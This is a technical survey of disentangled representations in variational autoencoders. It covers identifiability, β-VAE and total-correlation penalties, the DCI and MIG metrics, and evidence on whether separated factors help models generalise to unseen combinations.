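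This definition is narrower than the everyday one, and the discs do not satisfy it. Brightening a disc of area 4 moves the picture twice as far in pixel space as brightening a disc of area 1 by the same amount, because distance grows with the square root of the number of pixels changed. The singular value for brightness therefore depends on size, which violates C2. A decoder with one coordinate for size and one for brightness would be readable but not disentangled by Allen's definition.

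The link between diagonal encoders and the two conditions is looser than the theorem. For a decoder with Gaussian noise of variance τ², the best Gaussian encoding of a picture x has a covariance matrix Σ that satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βτ²) E[JᵀJ − Σₖ (xₖ − fₖ(z)) Hₖ]

Here E averages over the encoder's distribution for that picture, k indexes the pixels, and Hₖ contains the second derivatives of pixel k. A diagonal encoder can match this optimum only if the average on the right is diagonal, so training favours decoders that make it diagonal.

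But C1 requires JᵀJ to be diagonal at every point, and an average can be diagonal when its parts are not. An off-diagonal entry of 0.3 at some points can cancel one of −0.3 at others, or the Jacobian term can cancel the second-derivative term. Allen shows that if both terms are diagonal at every point near an encoding, C1 holds there exactly and C2 holds to a first approximation. Training does not guarantee this. Locatello and colleagues found in a large experimental study that VAEs separate factors in some training runs and not in others, and Allen suggests that the lack of a guarantee explains why.

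The formula may also explain why a larger β often improves disentanglement. A larger β widens the encodings, so the average covers more of the latent space and neighbouring encodings constrain the same points. In Allen's dSprites experiments, averaged over five runs, disentanglement broadly rose with β for diagonal encoders and showed no clear trend for full ones. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the two kinds of encoder gave reconstructions of similar quality. Aligning the axes therefore seems to have little effect on reconstruction quality by itself, though a large β may.

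### How both results can be true

Locatello and colleagues allow any decoder, whereas Allen considers only those that satisfy C1 and C2. If a decoder f satisfies both conditions, rotating the latent coordinates by 45 degrees before applying f gives a second decoder that produces the same pictures but generally breaks C1. As the impossibility theorem requires, no one can distinguish the two decoders from the pictures alone, but Allen's conditions rule out the second one in advance.

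With that restriction, Allen proves that the learned factors are the true ones, up to order and sign, if the process that generated the data and the learned decoder both satisfy C1 and C2 and produce exactly the same distribution of pictures. The proof also needs a technical condition that plays the same role as the distinct variances in PCA. This result uses both kinds of assumption that Locatello and colleagues called for. The diagonal encoder favours one solution, and that solution is the right one if the real process obeys C1 and C2, which no choice of encoder can ensure.

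In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested how much a VAE's ability to separate underlying factors depends on the data. They trained β-VAEs from many random starts and selected the run that separated the factors best and the run that mixed them most. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each picture, making the mixed encoding easier to decode and the separated one harder, without changing the underlying factors.

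Zietlow and colleagues scored the results with the mutual information gap. For each factor, this measures how much more information the most informative coordinate carries than the second most informative one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, the β-VAE's average score fell from 0.60 on the original pictures to 0.09 on the altered ones. With random noise of the same strength instead, it averaged 0.66. Individual runs varied widely, but all four kinds of VAE scored lower on the altered pictures. On these datasets, VAEs therefore separated the factors largely because the factors lined up with the directions of greatest local variation. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the same structure.

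### Labels and time

Extra information about each picture can replace some of these assumptions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019) introduced the iVAE, which replaces the fixed prior p(z) with a prior p(z | label) that depends on something known about the picture, such as its class or timestamp. The coordinates must be independent within each label, but their distributions can differ between labels.

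Suppose the discs come from two cameras. In the first camera's pictures, size has variance 4 and brightness has variance 1. In the second's, the variances are swapped. After a 45-degree rotation, u and v have a covariance of −1.5 for the first camera and +1.5 for the second. The rotated coordinates are not independent for either camera, so they no longer fit the prior.

The labels must change more than the averages of the latents. If the cameras differed only in average size and brightness, with all variances equal to 1, u and v would remain independent within each group, and the data could not distinguish them from size and brightness. Nonlinear decoders also need more than two groups. When the label changes both the means and the variances of n Gaussian latents, the iVAE theorem requires at least 2n + 1 sufficiently different labels, which is five for the discs' two latents. The decoder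 must also be one-to-one. Under these conditions, the model recovers the true latents up to their order and a separate rescaling of each one.

A proof of identifiability does not guarantee that a trained network will use the extra information. Slow-VAE has such a proof and assumes that only a few factors change much from one moment to the next, but its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13 when Zietlow and colleagues altered the pictures. The score of permutation contrastive learning, which also uses time but is not a VAE, rose from 0.44 to 0.47.

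### Independent factors and human concepts

Even a model that recovers the independent factors exactly may not recover concepts that people use, because those concepts are often correlated. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) gives the example of fruit, where shape and colour are separate concepts but not independent factors, because banana-shaped fruit is usually yellow and strawberry-shaped fruit almost never is.

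A linear VAE trained on such data would mix the two. Suppose "banana-shaped" and "yellow" each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and they affect the picture equally strongly in perpendicular directions. The principal components are then their sum, with variance 1.8, and their difference, with variance 0.2. The axes of the diagonal encoder that separated size from brightness would now lie at 45 degrees to both concepts. One coordinate would mean roughly "like a typical banana" and the other "yellower than its shape suggests". Both are real properties of fruit, but few people would use them to describe it. Kalinin likewise finds that aligning the axes does not by itself separate physical factors.

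Almudévar and Ortega propose a definition that allows for correlated factors. A coordinate for shape may carry information about colour, but once the true shape is known, the coordinate must add nothing about colour or anything else in the picture. It must also contain all the information the picture holds about shape. A code with one coordinate for shape and one for colour meets this definition, but a code that uses their sum and difference does not. Checking whether a code meets it, however, requires someone to choose shape and colour as the factors of interest and label the pictures with them.

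## Can a VAE be trained to give each coordinate one meaning, and at what cost?

A plain VAE aligns some of its coordinates with the factors in its data, but only loosely and not in every training run. From 2016 onwards, several groups changed the training objective to get this alignment more often. The first changes raised the weight on the whole KL term, and later ones penalised particular parts of it.

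### Raising β

In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), Higgins, Matthey and colleagues aimed to reconstruct images as accurately as possible while keeping the KL term below a fixed limit. Writing this as a single loss gives the VAE loss with the KL term multiplied by β, where a tighter limit corresponds to a larger β.

A VAE with ten latent coordinates was trained on the 737,280 pictures of hearts, ovals and squares in dSprites. With β = 4, one coordinate followed horizontal position, another vertical position and a third size. Two more followed rotation, apparently as its sine and cosine. The other five settled at the prior and carried no information. With β = 0, the coordinates mixed the factors.

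Separation of the factors was best at intermediate values of β, because a very large β left too little information in the latent vector to represent them. The best value also changed with the number of latent coordinates.

Models that separated the factors well often produced blurry reconstructions, while the sharpest reconstructions often came from models that mixed the factors. Higgins and colleagues suggested this was one reason earlier researchers had overlooked VAEs' ability to separate factors, since engineers usually choose between VAEs by reconstruction quality.

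### Three parts of the KL term

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, explain why one weight has both effects. Averaged over all the pictures, the KL term is a sum of three parts:

average KL = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

Here q(z) is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole collection, including the encoder's noise. The first part is the mutual information between a picture and its latent vector. The second is the total correlation, which measures how far the coordinates are from being statistically independent. The third compares the distribution of each coordinate with the prior.

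Suppose two Gaussian coordinates describe the discs. Each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the collection, their correlation is 0.6, and the encoder's noise has variance 0.1 on each. The average KL term is then 2.30, made up of 2.08 for mutual information, 0.22 for total correlation and 0 for the third part. Raising β from 1 to 4 adds 6.24 to the penalty on mutual information and 0.67 to the penalty on total correlation. About nine-tenths of the added penalty therefore falls on information that the decoder needs to draw the disc.

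*Disentangling by Factorising* identified the same conflict and proposed FactorVAE, which leaves the KL term at its normal weight and adds a separate penalty on total correlation. Computing total correlation exactly would require encoding every picture at each step, so FactorVAE instead trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell real latent vectors from shuffled ones. A shuffled vector takes each coordinate from a different picture, which makes its coordinates independent. The easier the two kinds are to tell apart, the larger the total correlation.

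The β-TC-VAE of Chen and colleagues also penalises total correlation, but estimates it from each batch of training pictures, without a second network. It keeps the mutual information and per-coordinate terms at weight 1 and raises only the weight on total correlation.

In DIP-VAE, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, use covariances, which are easier to compute. They add this penalty to the VAE loss:

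λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

In version I of DIP-VAE, the penalised matrix C is the covariance matrix of the encoder's means, and in version II it is that of the noisy latent vectors. Version I makes the means vary along every coordinate, so a model with more coordinates than factors may split one factor across several of them. Version II allows the spare coordinates to contain only noise. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes DIP-VAE as related to the total-correlation methods and as pushing q(z) towards the factorised prior. However, covariance measures only linear dependence, so two coordinates can satisfy the penalty and still depend on each other.

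Independence is also a weaker property than disentanglement. *Disentangling by Factorising* points out that total correlation is zero when all coordinates but one have collapsed to the prior. Coordinates can also be fully independent while each mixes every factor, by the impossibility theorem.

### Two scores: DCI and MIG

The first disentanglement scores could be high even when a model had missed a factor. Higgins and colleagues changed one factor between two pictures and trained a linear classifier to identify that factor from the change in the latent vector. *Disentangling by Factorising* reports a β-VAE that did not encode orientation but still scored 100% on a version of this test, because the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination.

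Most studies now report DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A researcher with labelled data trains a probe, a separate model that predicts each true factor from the latent vector. The researcher then records how much each coordinate i contributes to predicting each factor j as an importance Rᵢⱼ, scaled so that the importances for each factor sum to 1. The disentanglement of coordinate i is

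Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ), with Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

H is the entropy, with logarithms in base equal to the number of factors. Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each coordinate's total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor across the coordinates, and informativeness measures how well the probe predicts the factors. A single "DCI" figure usually refers to the disentanglement score, as it does below.

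Suppose one coordinate has importance 0.9 for a disc's size and 0.1 for its brightness, and a second has the reverse. Each coordinate's importances have an entropy of 0.47, so DCI is 0.53. If the coordinates instead store size plus brightness and size minus brightness, all the importances are 0.5 and DCI is 0, even though a linear probe recovers both factors perfectly. A low DCI therefore shows only that the coordinates don't each have one meaning. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) use such a mixed code to argue for an additional score, explicitness, which measures how simple a probe can be and still extract the information. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies this extended set of scores to the features that interpretability methods find.

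The mutual information gap (MIG), the score that Zietlow and colleagues used, comes from Chen and colleagues:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

Here v₁ to v_K are the true factors, H(vₖ) is the entropy of factor vₖ, and z_best and z_second are the most and second most informative coordinates about vₖ.

The two scores can disagree. In the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues, two coordinates together represented rotation. If neither encodes anything else, both get a perfect Dᵢ, but the gap for rotation is close to zero because the second coordinate is about as informative as the first.

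### Does separation require blur?

The newer methods lost much less reconstruction quality than β-VAE. *Disentangling by Factorising* compared FactorVAE and β-VAE on dSprites using its own score, which is based on which coordinate varies least when one factor is held fixed. At their best settings, FactorVAE scored about 0.82 and β-VAE about 0.73, averaged over ten random starts, with roughly the same reconstruction error. On Shapes3D the best scores were similar, but FactorVAE's error was lower (3,515 against 3,570) and barely above a plain VAE's.

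Kumar and colleagues report that DIP-VAE matched the sample quality of a plain VAE while separating factors better than β-VAE. Chen and colleagues found that as β rose, β-TC-VAE reached higher MIG scores than β-VAE and remained a better model of the data. They also found that removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference. This penalty therefore seems to do little harm at its normal weight, and much of the blur in β-VAE seems to have come from increasing that weight.

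These results weaken the claim that a VAE with a readable latent space must reconstruct badly, at least for simple pictures with a few independent factors. They don't establish how often a method succeeds. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, β-TC-VAE had the highest median score, but some of its runs still scored poorly.

### Random starts and the need for labels

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE, both versions of DIP-VAE and a variant that gradually loosens the limit on information. They trained each method on seven datasets at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random starts per strength, for a total of more than 12,000 models.

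No method was consistently best, and the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a run with a poor setting to outscore a run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the estimated total correlation showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Copying settings from a labelled dataset helped only a little. A setting chosen for its high score did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials with the same dataset and score but a new random start. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was different too. So besides any loss of reconstruction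 quality, separating factors this way requires labelling enough data to find out which run worked.

The study also found that stronger regularisation generally made the coordinates of the noisy latent vectors less correlated, as intended. But most researchers use the encoder's means as the representation, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariance of the means directly, was the exception.

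For example, if the means on two coordinates have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, adding independent noise with variance 0.9 to each lowers the correlation to 0.09. If the values are Gaussian, the noise lowers their total correlation from 0.83 to 0.004.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether more disentangled models let a classifier learn from fewer labels, by comparing its accuracy after 100 examples with its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably do better on this measure. They advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

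### What happens inside the decoder

In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) looked for another drawback by altering latent coordinates. They encoded a picture, set one coordinate to a chosen value between −3 and 3, decoded the result, and measured the squared change in the output. The coordinate's causal effect strength is this squared change averaged over pictures.

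They trained a plain VAE, β-VAE with β = 4, FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE, DIP-VAE-II and VQ-VAE, which rounds each latent vector to the nearest entry in a codebook. Each model was trained from three random starts on each of five datasets, giving 90 runs. The continuous models all had ten latent coordinates and the same basic encoder and decoder. The datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, CelebA (faces), SmallNORB (greyscale pictures of objects) and MPI3D (colour pictures with seven factors).

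The table compares the plain VAE with β-VAE.

| Dataset | Labelled factors | DCI, plain VAE | DCI, β = 4 | Effect strength, plain VAE | Effect strength, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 0.100 | 0.305 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Shapes3D | 6 | 0.669 | 0.805 | 22.8 | 18.8 |
| SmallNORB | 5 | 0.268 | 0.223 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| MPI3D | 7 | – | – | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| CelebA | 10 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 15.9 | 14.9 |

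Effect strength fell on all five datasets, but DCI rose on only two. On MPI3D, unused coordinates caused the DCI calculation to fail, and MIG fell from 0.085 to 0.049.

Roy and colleagues found that effect strength and DCI had a correlation of −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on Shapes3D across the continuous models, so coordinates had weaker effects in models that separated them better. The correlations on CelebA (0.18) and SmallNORB (0.49) were not significant. A sweep of β on dSprites with a single random start showed a similar pattern. As β rose from 1 to 16, effect strength fell steadily from 8.1 to 3.1, while DCI rose from 0.09 to 0.57 with a dip at β = 8.

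They argue that a larger β pushes some coordinates towards the prior, so they barely affect the output, and the remaining ones specialise. This works if the model has more coordinates than it needs. When the number of factors approaches the number of coordinates, too few coordinates stay active and the factors have to share them. Roy and colleagues call this the capacity bottleneck, and they advise using many more coordinates than factors or choosing a method that doesn't suppress coordinates.

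### How strong is the evidence for a trade-off?

The two large correlations are based on only five models for dSprites and four for Shapes3D. Without β-VAE, the dSprites correlation drops to about −0.42. The Shapes3D correlation leaves out DIP-VAE-II because one of its runs produced an infinite DCI. Including that model's two valid runs gives about −0.92, so the pattern on Shapes3D doesn't depend on leaving it out.

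The β-TC-VAE in Roy and colleagues' study was also a duplicate of the plain VAE, because they gave all three parts of its KL term a weight of 1. Differences between the two, such as a DCI of 0.090 against 0.100 on dSprites, therefore reflect only variation between runs and in the estimate of the KL term. The study provides no evidence of how a real β-TC-VAE would perform.

Three random starts are few for methods whose results vary this much. The three β-VAE runs on dSprites had DCI scores from 0.157 to 0.471, and a standard 95% interval for their mean would run from below zero to about 0.7. Roy and colleagues report a much narrower interval, from 0.176 to 0.434, but it covers only one standard deviation either side of the mean. Still, even the worst of these runs beat the plain VAE's average, and the improvement is consistent with earlier work.

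Roy and colleagues did not tune the settings for each dataset, so that they could compare the methods under the same conditions. This may have put FactorVAE at a disadvantage. Its DCI on dSprites stayed between 0.130 and 0.138 as its penalty weight rose eightfold, which suggests that the penalty had little effect. Because they used batches of 512 pictures, Roy and colleagues made at most about 43,000 training updates, whereas *Disentangling by Factorising* used batches of 64 and 300,000 updates.

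The capacity bottleneck is a plausible explanation, but the number of factors does not predict the results well. SmallNORB has five factors, the same number as dSprites, yet its DCI fell. On MPI3D, eight coordinates remained active for seven factors. On dSprites, where suppression is supposed to explain the improvement, all ten coordinates of the β-VAE still counted as active. The results also depend on the metric, since MIG rose on SmallNORB and CelebA when DCI fell. β may instead remove the factors that change the fewest pixels, however many factors there are, as the collapse threshold for a single factor predicts. Varying the number of latent coordinates could help to decide between the two explanations, but Roy and colleagues kept it at ten.

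The larger β in a β-VAE could cause both the separation and the lower effect strength, without either causing the other. In a linear VAE with pixel noise of variance 1, the squared slope of the decoder along a principal component is the component's variance minus β. For a component with variance 10, raising β from 1 to 4 lowers the squared slope from 9 to 6. Effect strength falls by a third, although the axes stay in the same place.

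Roy and colleagues conclude that models with higher DCI had lower effect strength on every dataset they tested, but their correlations support this on only two. Effect strength does not measure reconstruction error or generalisation. A coordinate with a weak effect may represent a factor that changes few pixels, and the decoder may still draw that factor correctly in new pictures. On dSprites, the probe's informativeness was similar for the two models (0.67 and 0.72), so β-VAE seems to have rearranged the information about the factors without losing much of it.

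### Correlated factors

All these penalties favour independent coordinates, which is a problem when the factors are correlated. Its severity depends on how strong the correlation is. Chen and colleagues trained models on computer-drawn faces that differed only in pose, with some poses up to four times as common as others. β-TC-VAE could still separate the two angles that define the pose, though in fewer runs.

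Higgins and colleagues tried a more extreme case, a blob with four arms whose lengths varied in two linked pairs. Some combinations, such as a long third arm with a short fourth one, never occurred. The VAE used one coordinate for each pair, plus a third coordinate that switched between two halves of one pair's range. This describes the pictures efficiently, but a person would probably have described each of the four arms separately.

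The labelled attributes in CelebA are also correlated, some of them strongly, such as "male" and "no beard". None of the penalties Roy and colleagues tested raised DCI above the plain VAE's 0.099, which they attribute to this correlation. But with scores so close to zero, none of the models separated the attributes, so the comparison can't show which method handles correlation best.

Correlation between properties can also distort the scores. Suppose half the fruit in a collection is banana-shaped, half is yellow, and the two properties agree in 90% of cases. A code with one perfect coordinate for shape and another for colour should get the maximum score. But the shape coordinate also provides 0.53 bits of information about colour, out of the 1 bit needed to determine it, and the colour coordinate provides as much about shape. MIG is therefore only 0.47.

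Almudévar and Ortega avoid this by scoring each coordinate on minimality and sufficiency, the two requirements of their definition. They report that, unlike existing scores, theirs work for correlated factors as well as independent ones.

### Using class labels

Labels can also be used during training. The iVAE uses them to make the latent variables identifiable. Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, aim more modestly for pictures of the same class to use the same coordinates.

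The starting point is variational sparse coding, a VAE in which most coordinates are exactly zero for any one picture. The encoder also outputs the probability that each coordinate is nonzero. A person then has only a few numbers to interpret per picture, but two pictures of boots might use different coordinates.

Sangari Abiz and colleagues add a penalty, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, when a coordinate's probability of being active differs between inputs of the same class. If a coordinate is active with probability 0.9 for one boot and 0.1 for another, the penalty is 0.37. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it is only 0.01. Active coordinates can still take different values, so all boots might use the same coordinate for height, with a different value for each boot.

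Unlike the other penalties, this one allows factors that exist only in some classes. In the experiments, related classes such as boots, sandals and sneakers shared more active coordinates than unrelated ones. But the class labels affect only which coordinates are active, so a coordinate that every boot uses could still mix height with colour.

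## Do separated factors help a model generalise?

Ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions make 1,000 possible pictures, but a model that represents the three factors separately has only 30 values to learn. If it is trained on red triangles and blue squares, it should be able to handle a blue triangle. The encoder would set one part of the latent vector to "triangle" and another to "blue", and the decoder would draw what each part specifies. A model that mixes shape and colour lacks this advantage, and may encode a blue triangle in a region of the latent space that no training picture occupied.

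This argument holds only if the encoder places the new picture correctly in the latent space and the decoder can draw a picture from a combination of factors it has never received. A high disentanglement score on the training pictures does not establish either condition.

### An early success

Higgins and colleagues tested the argument in 2016. They removed some combinations of factors from dSprites, including every small square, and kept about 55% of the pictures. Small hearts, small ovals and larger squares remained. They trained a VAE with β = 4, which separated the factors, and one with β = 0, which mixed them. They then tested both models on pairs of pictures from the removed combinations, using their usual disentanglement test, in which a linear classifier identifies the factor that differs between two pictures. The classifier did well with the separated model and much worse with the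 mixed one.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier chose between horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation, so an encoder that encoded a small square as a small oval could still get a perfect score. The test also didn't require the decoder to generate any images. Setting β to 0 also removes the pressure that smooths the latent space, so the two models differed in more than how well they separated the factors.

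### Drawing the missing combination

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, asked models to reconstruct the missing pictures. They trained plain VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and Shapes3D, with three kinds of gap in the training data. On dSprites these were:

- *Recombination to element:* training lacks one combination of all five factors. Dividing each factor into three gives 243 blocks, and the missing block contained ovals of certain sizes and rotations in the bottom-right corner.
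- *Recombination to range:* training contains no squares in the right half of the picture, which removes a sixth of the data. Squares still appear on the left, and hearts and ovals on the right.
- *Extrapolation:* training contains nothing at all in the right half.

Every model could fill the single missing block, and none could fill the larger gaps. How well a model separated the factors made no difference, even though Montero and colleagues reported the most disentangled of three runs for each setting. They also trained a decoder alone, with the true factor values as input, and it too failed to draw a square on the right.

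When they failed, models that mixed the factors tended to draw a blob in the right place, while models that separated them drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. A model can succeed on the single block without recombining factors, because training included almost identical ovals at slightly different rotations.

Training only on reconstruction may do little to teach a decoder how factors combine. Montero and colleagues therefore trained another VAE to take two pictures and an instruction, such as "shape", and draw the first picture with the shape of the second. The table gives this model's disentanglement score and its reconstruction error, measured as negative log-likelihood.

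| Test | Disentanglement | Error, training pictures | Error, held-out pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination to range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

This task produced well-separated factors without raising β, but the larger gaps still defeated the model.

### Is the encoder or the decoder at fault?

*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of task to examine where the latent vectors of the missing pictures ended up, concentrating on models with alignment scores above about 0.95. Given a square on the right, these models typically drew an oval in the correct position. The error arose in the encoder, which placed the unfamiliar squares among the latent vectors of familiar pictures. The 2016 classifier could not have detected this error.

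Changing how the encoder was trained did not help. An encoder trained to output the true factor values directly still shifted unseen combinations towards ones it had seen. The encoder also failed when Montero and colleagues trained a whole model on all the pictures, froze its decoder, and retrained only the encoder on the reduced set. Since the 2021 decoder failed even with perfect inputs, the argument for separation can fail at either the encoder or the decoder.

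The models did succeed when the factors in the missing combinations controlled different parts of the picture. After training without any scenes that combined a warm-coloured floor with a cold-coloured wall, they reconstructed such scenes correctly. A model can learn the floor pixels and the wall pixels independently, whereas shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. Four years later, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still treats factors that interact in this way as the hard case.

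Interaction between factors may be only part of the explanation. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that VAEs correctly encoded and decoded some unseen combinations on Shapes3D, such as the smallest object size with the largest viewing angle. Size and viewing angle probably affect some of the same pixels, but both vary along a scale, whereas the failures in *Lost in Latent Space* all involved shape, which has no natural order. Montero and colleagues tried a model with discrete latent variables in case the lack of order was the problem, and it failed too. They tried only one such model on one dataset, so the question remains open.

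### New inputs for the predictor or for the encoder

Many applications use no decoder and instead feed the latent vector to a second model, the predictor. Separation might help the predictor even if it does nothing for the encoder. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,080 β-VAEs trained on a million simulated pictures of a robot finger and a coloured cube. The pictures varied in seven factors and covered less than 0.1% of the possible combinations. Half of the VAEs learned from pairs of pictures that differed in one factor, and only these achieved high disentanglement.

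One set of tests used a VAE trained on cubes of eight colours and a predictor trained on only some of those colours, for example red alone. The predictor then had to estimate factors such as the cube's position for the other colours. Predictors made smaller errors when the VAE had separated the factors better. This relationship was strong for gradient-boosted trees, which use one coordinate at each split. It was mild for neural networks, which improved reliably only when the separation was near-perfect.

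Separation can matter when a predictor is trained only on red cubes and then tested on other colours. Let p be a cube's position and c its colour, with c = 0 for red. A mixed code stores p + c and p − c. Both equal p for red cubes, so the predictor can learn to use either one. If it uses p + c, its answer is off by 1 for a cube with c = 1. A separated code stores p and c separately, so the predictor can read p directly, and nothing in training leads it to use c, which never varied.

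The other tests changed the encoder's inputs too, using cube colours that the VAE had never seen or photographs of the real robot. In these tests, disentanglement had only a minor effect. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, explains that an encoder given an unfamiliar colour often gets the cube's rotation wrong as well, even if it separated rotation from colour perfectly on the training data. Adding noise to the input pictures during VAE training helped much more. With this noise, predictors located the cube in real photographs to within 5% of the range on each axis, on average.

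Dittadi also reports on 11,520 robot-control policies, trained to reach the cube or push it to a target. Disentanglement had a negligible effect on how well these policies handled new colours, even when the VAE had seen those colours and separated the factors perfectly. The benefit for predictors therefore does not necessarily extend to harder tasks.

### A decoder that mixes the factors again

The 2021 experiment showed that a decoder can fail even with perfect inputs, but it did not show how. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues studied a task simple enough to trace the failure through the network. The decoder receives two coordinates, x and y, and must draw a blurry spot, or bump, at that position in an N × N picture. Separate input units carry x and y, so the factors are fully separate at the start. Training covers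 every position outside a central square, so the network sees every value of x and of y.

When asked for a bump inside the square, the network drew several bumps in the wrong places. Liang and colleagues found that it was overlaying memorised training pictures. For the position (14, 14), it combined pictures of bumps at x = 14 with pictures of bumps at y = 14. Its output was close to the sum of two other outputs, one with the correct x and an averaged y, and one with an averaged x and the correct y. The network in effect used training pictures that matched x or y, but the task requires a bump that matches both.

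To see what happened on the way, they measured how each layer's activations change when x or y changes. If J is the table of these slopes and g = JᵀJ, their score is

factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

The score equals 1 when x and y change the activations in perpendicular directions, and falls to 0.5 when both change them in the same direction. A correct decoder would end with a score of 1, because moving a bump sideways and moving it upwards change the picture in perpendicular directions. In the trained networks, the score fell from layer to layer, and the layers stretched and distorted the held-out region especially. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the hole in the training pictures, which never show a bump centred in the middle. The layers bend the coordinates to fit these pictures, which mixes x and y again.

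Separating factors in the latent layer is not enough for compositional generalisation, because the decoder must also keep them separate until they reach the output. If the latent vector is readable, we can see what the decoder receives, but to predict how the model will handle a new combination of factors, we also need to know what the later layers do with that input.

### Repairing the decoder

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the decoder compose. One was to change its architecture by giving every value of x and every value of y its own N × N grid of weights, the same size as the picture. They also added two penalties, one that pushed each grid towards a few dominant patterns and one that discouraged the grids from storing individual positions. The grids then developed stripes. The grid for x = 14 marked a column and the grid for y = 14 marked a row, so the later layers could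 draw the bump where they crossed. This also worked when the missing region was a corner instead of the centre.

Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on held-out ones. The penalty against storing positions improved the held-out pictures most, but on its own it raised the error on familiar positions. With both penalties, the network drew the held-out positions best, and its error on familiar positions stayed low, though slightly higher than without the penalties.

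The other repair changed the training data instead of the architecture. Liang and colleagues added pictures of vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing only one value of x or y. A network trained only on stripes drew a plus sign when given both coordinates, including at positions in the held-out region. When the training set also included some ordinary bumps from outside that region, the network drew proper bumps inside it. With bumps alone, the number of training pictures needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as N³, where N is the width of the picture. With both stripes and bumps, it grew in proportion to N.

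Both repairs make the network represent each factor in the layout of the picture itself. This may also explain an exception in *Lost in Latent Space*, where a model with a spatial broadcast decoder placed circles correctly in a central region missing from its training data. This decoder copies the latent vector to every pixel location and adds that pixel's coordinates. The model failed when the pictures contained both squares and triangles.

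Liang and colleagues do not claim that their repairs work in every case. A stripe can naturally represent "x = 14, any y", but nobody can draw a square that has no position. The data repair also needs someone to know the factors in advance and produce examples of each one alone.

### When can composition be guaranteed?

A guarantee of generalisation requires a restriction on how factors combine, because many decoders that agree on every training picture could otherwise disagree on new ones. The simplest restriction is that the factors' effects add up. Suppose two lamps light the same wall, and one pixel has the value 0.3 when both are dim and 0.5 when either one alone is bright. With both bright, it must be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes a proof that an additive decoder that fits the training combinations is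 also correct on every other combination of the same values.

The discs do not satisfy this restriction. If dim discs have brightness 0.4 and bright ones 0.8, a pixel inside the large discs but outside the small ones has value 0 for both small discs and 0.4 for the large dim one. Addition predicts 0 + 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 for the large bright disc, but the correct value is 0.8.

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, work with a broader class, for which an earlier proof also guarantees composition:

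f(z) = Σₖ fₖ(zₖ) + Σ_α c_α z^α

Each zₖ is a slot, a group of latent coordinates for one concept such as an animal or a background. The first sum adds the separate effects of the slots. The second allows interactions, but only as products of latent coordinates up to a fixed degree, with weights c_α. The bumps fall outside even this class, because each pixel's value is the product of a bell curve in x and a bell curve in y, and no such polynomial equals that product.

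A designer can build this form into a decoder because it refers only to the latent coordinates, which are known even for combinations missing from the data. Brady and colleagues show that the corresponding rule for an encoder depends on the directions in which real pictures vary in pixel space. Nobody knows these directions for unseen combinations, so Brady and colleagues consider it infeasible to impose the rule on an encoder.

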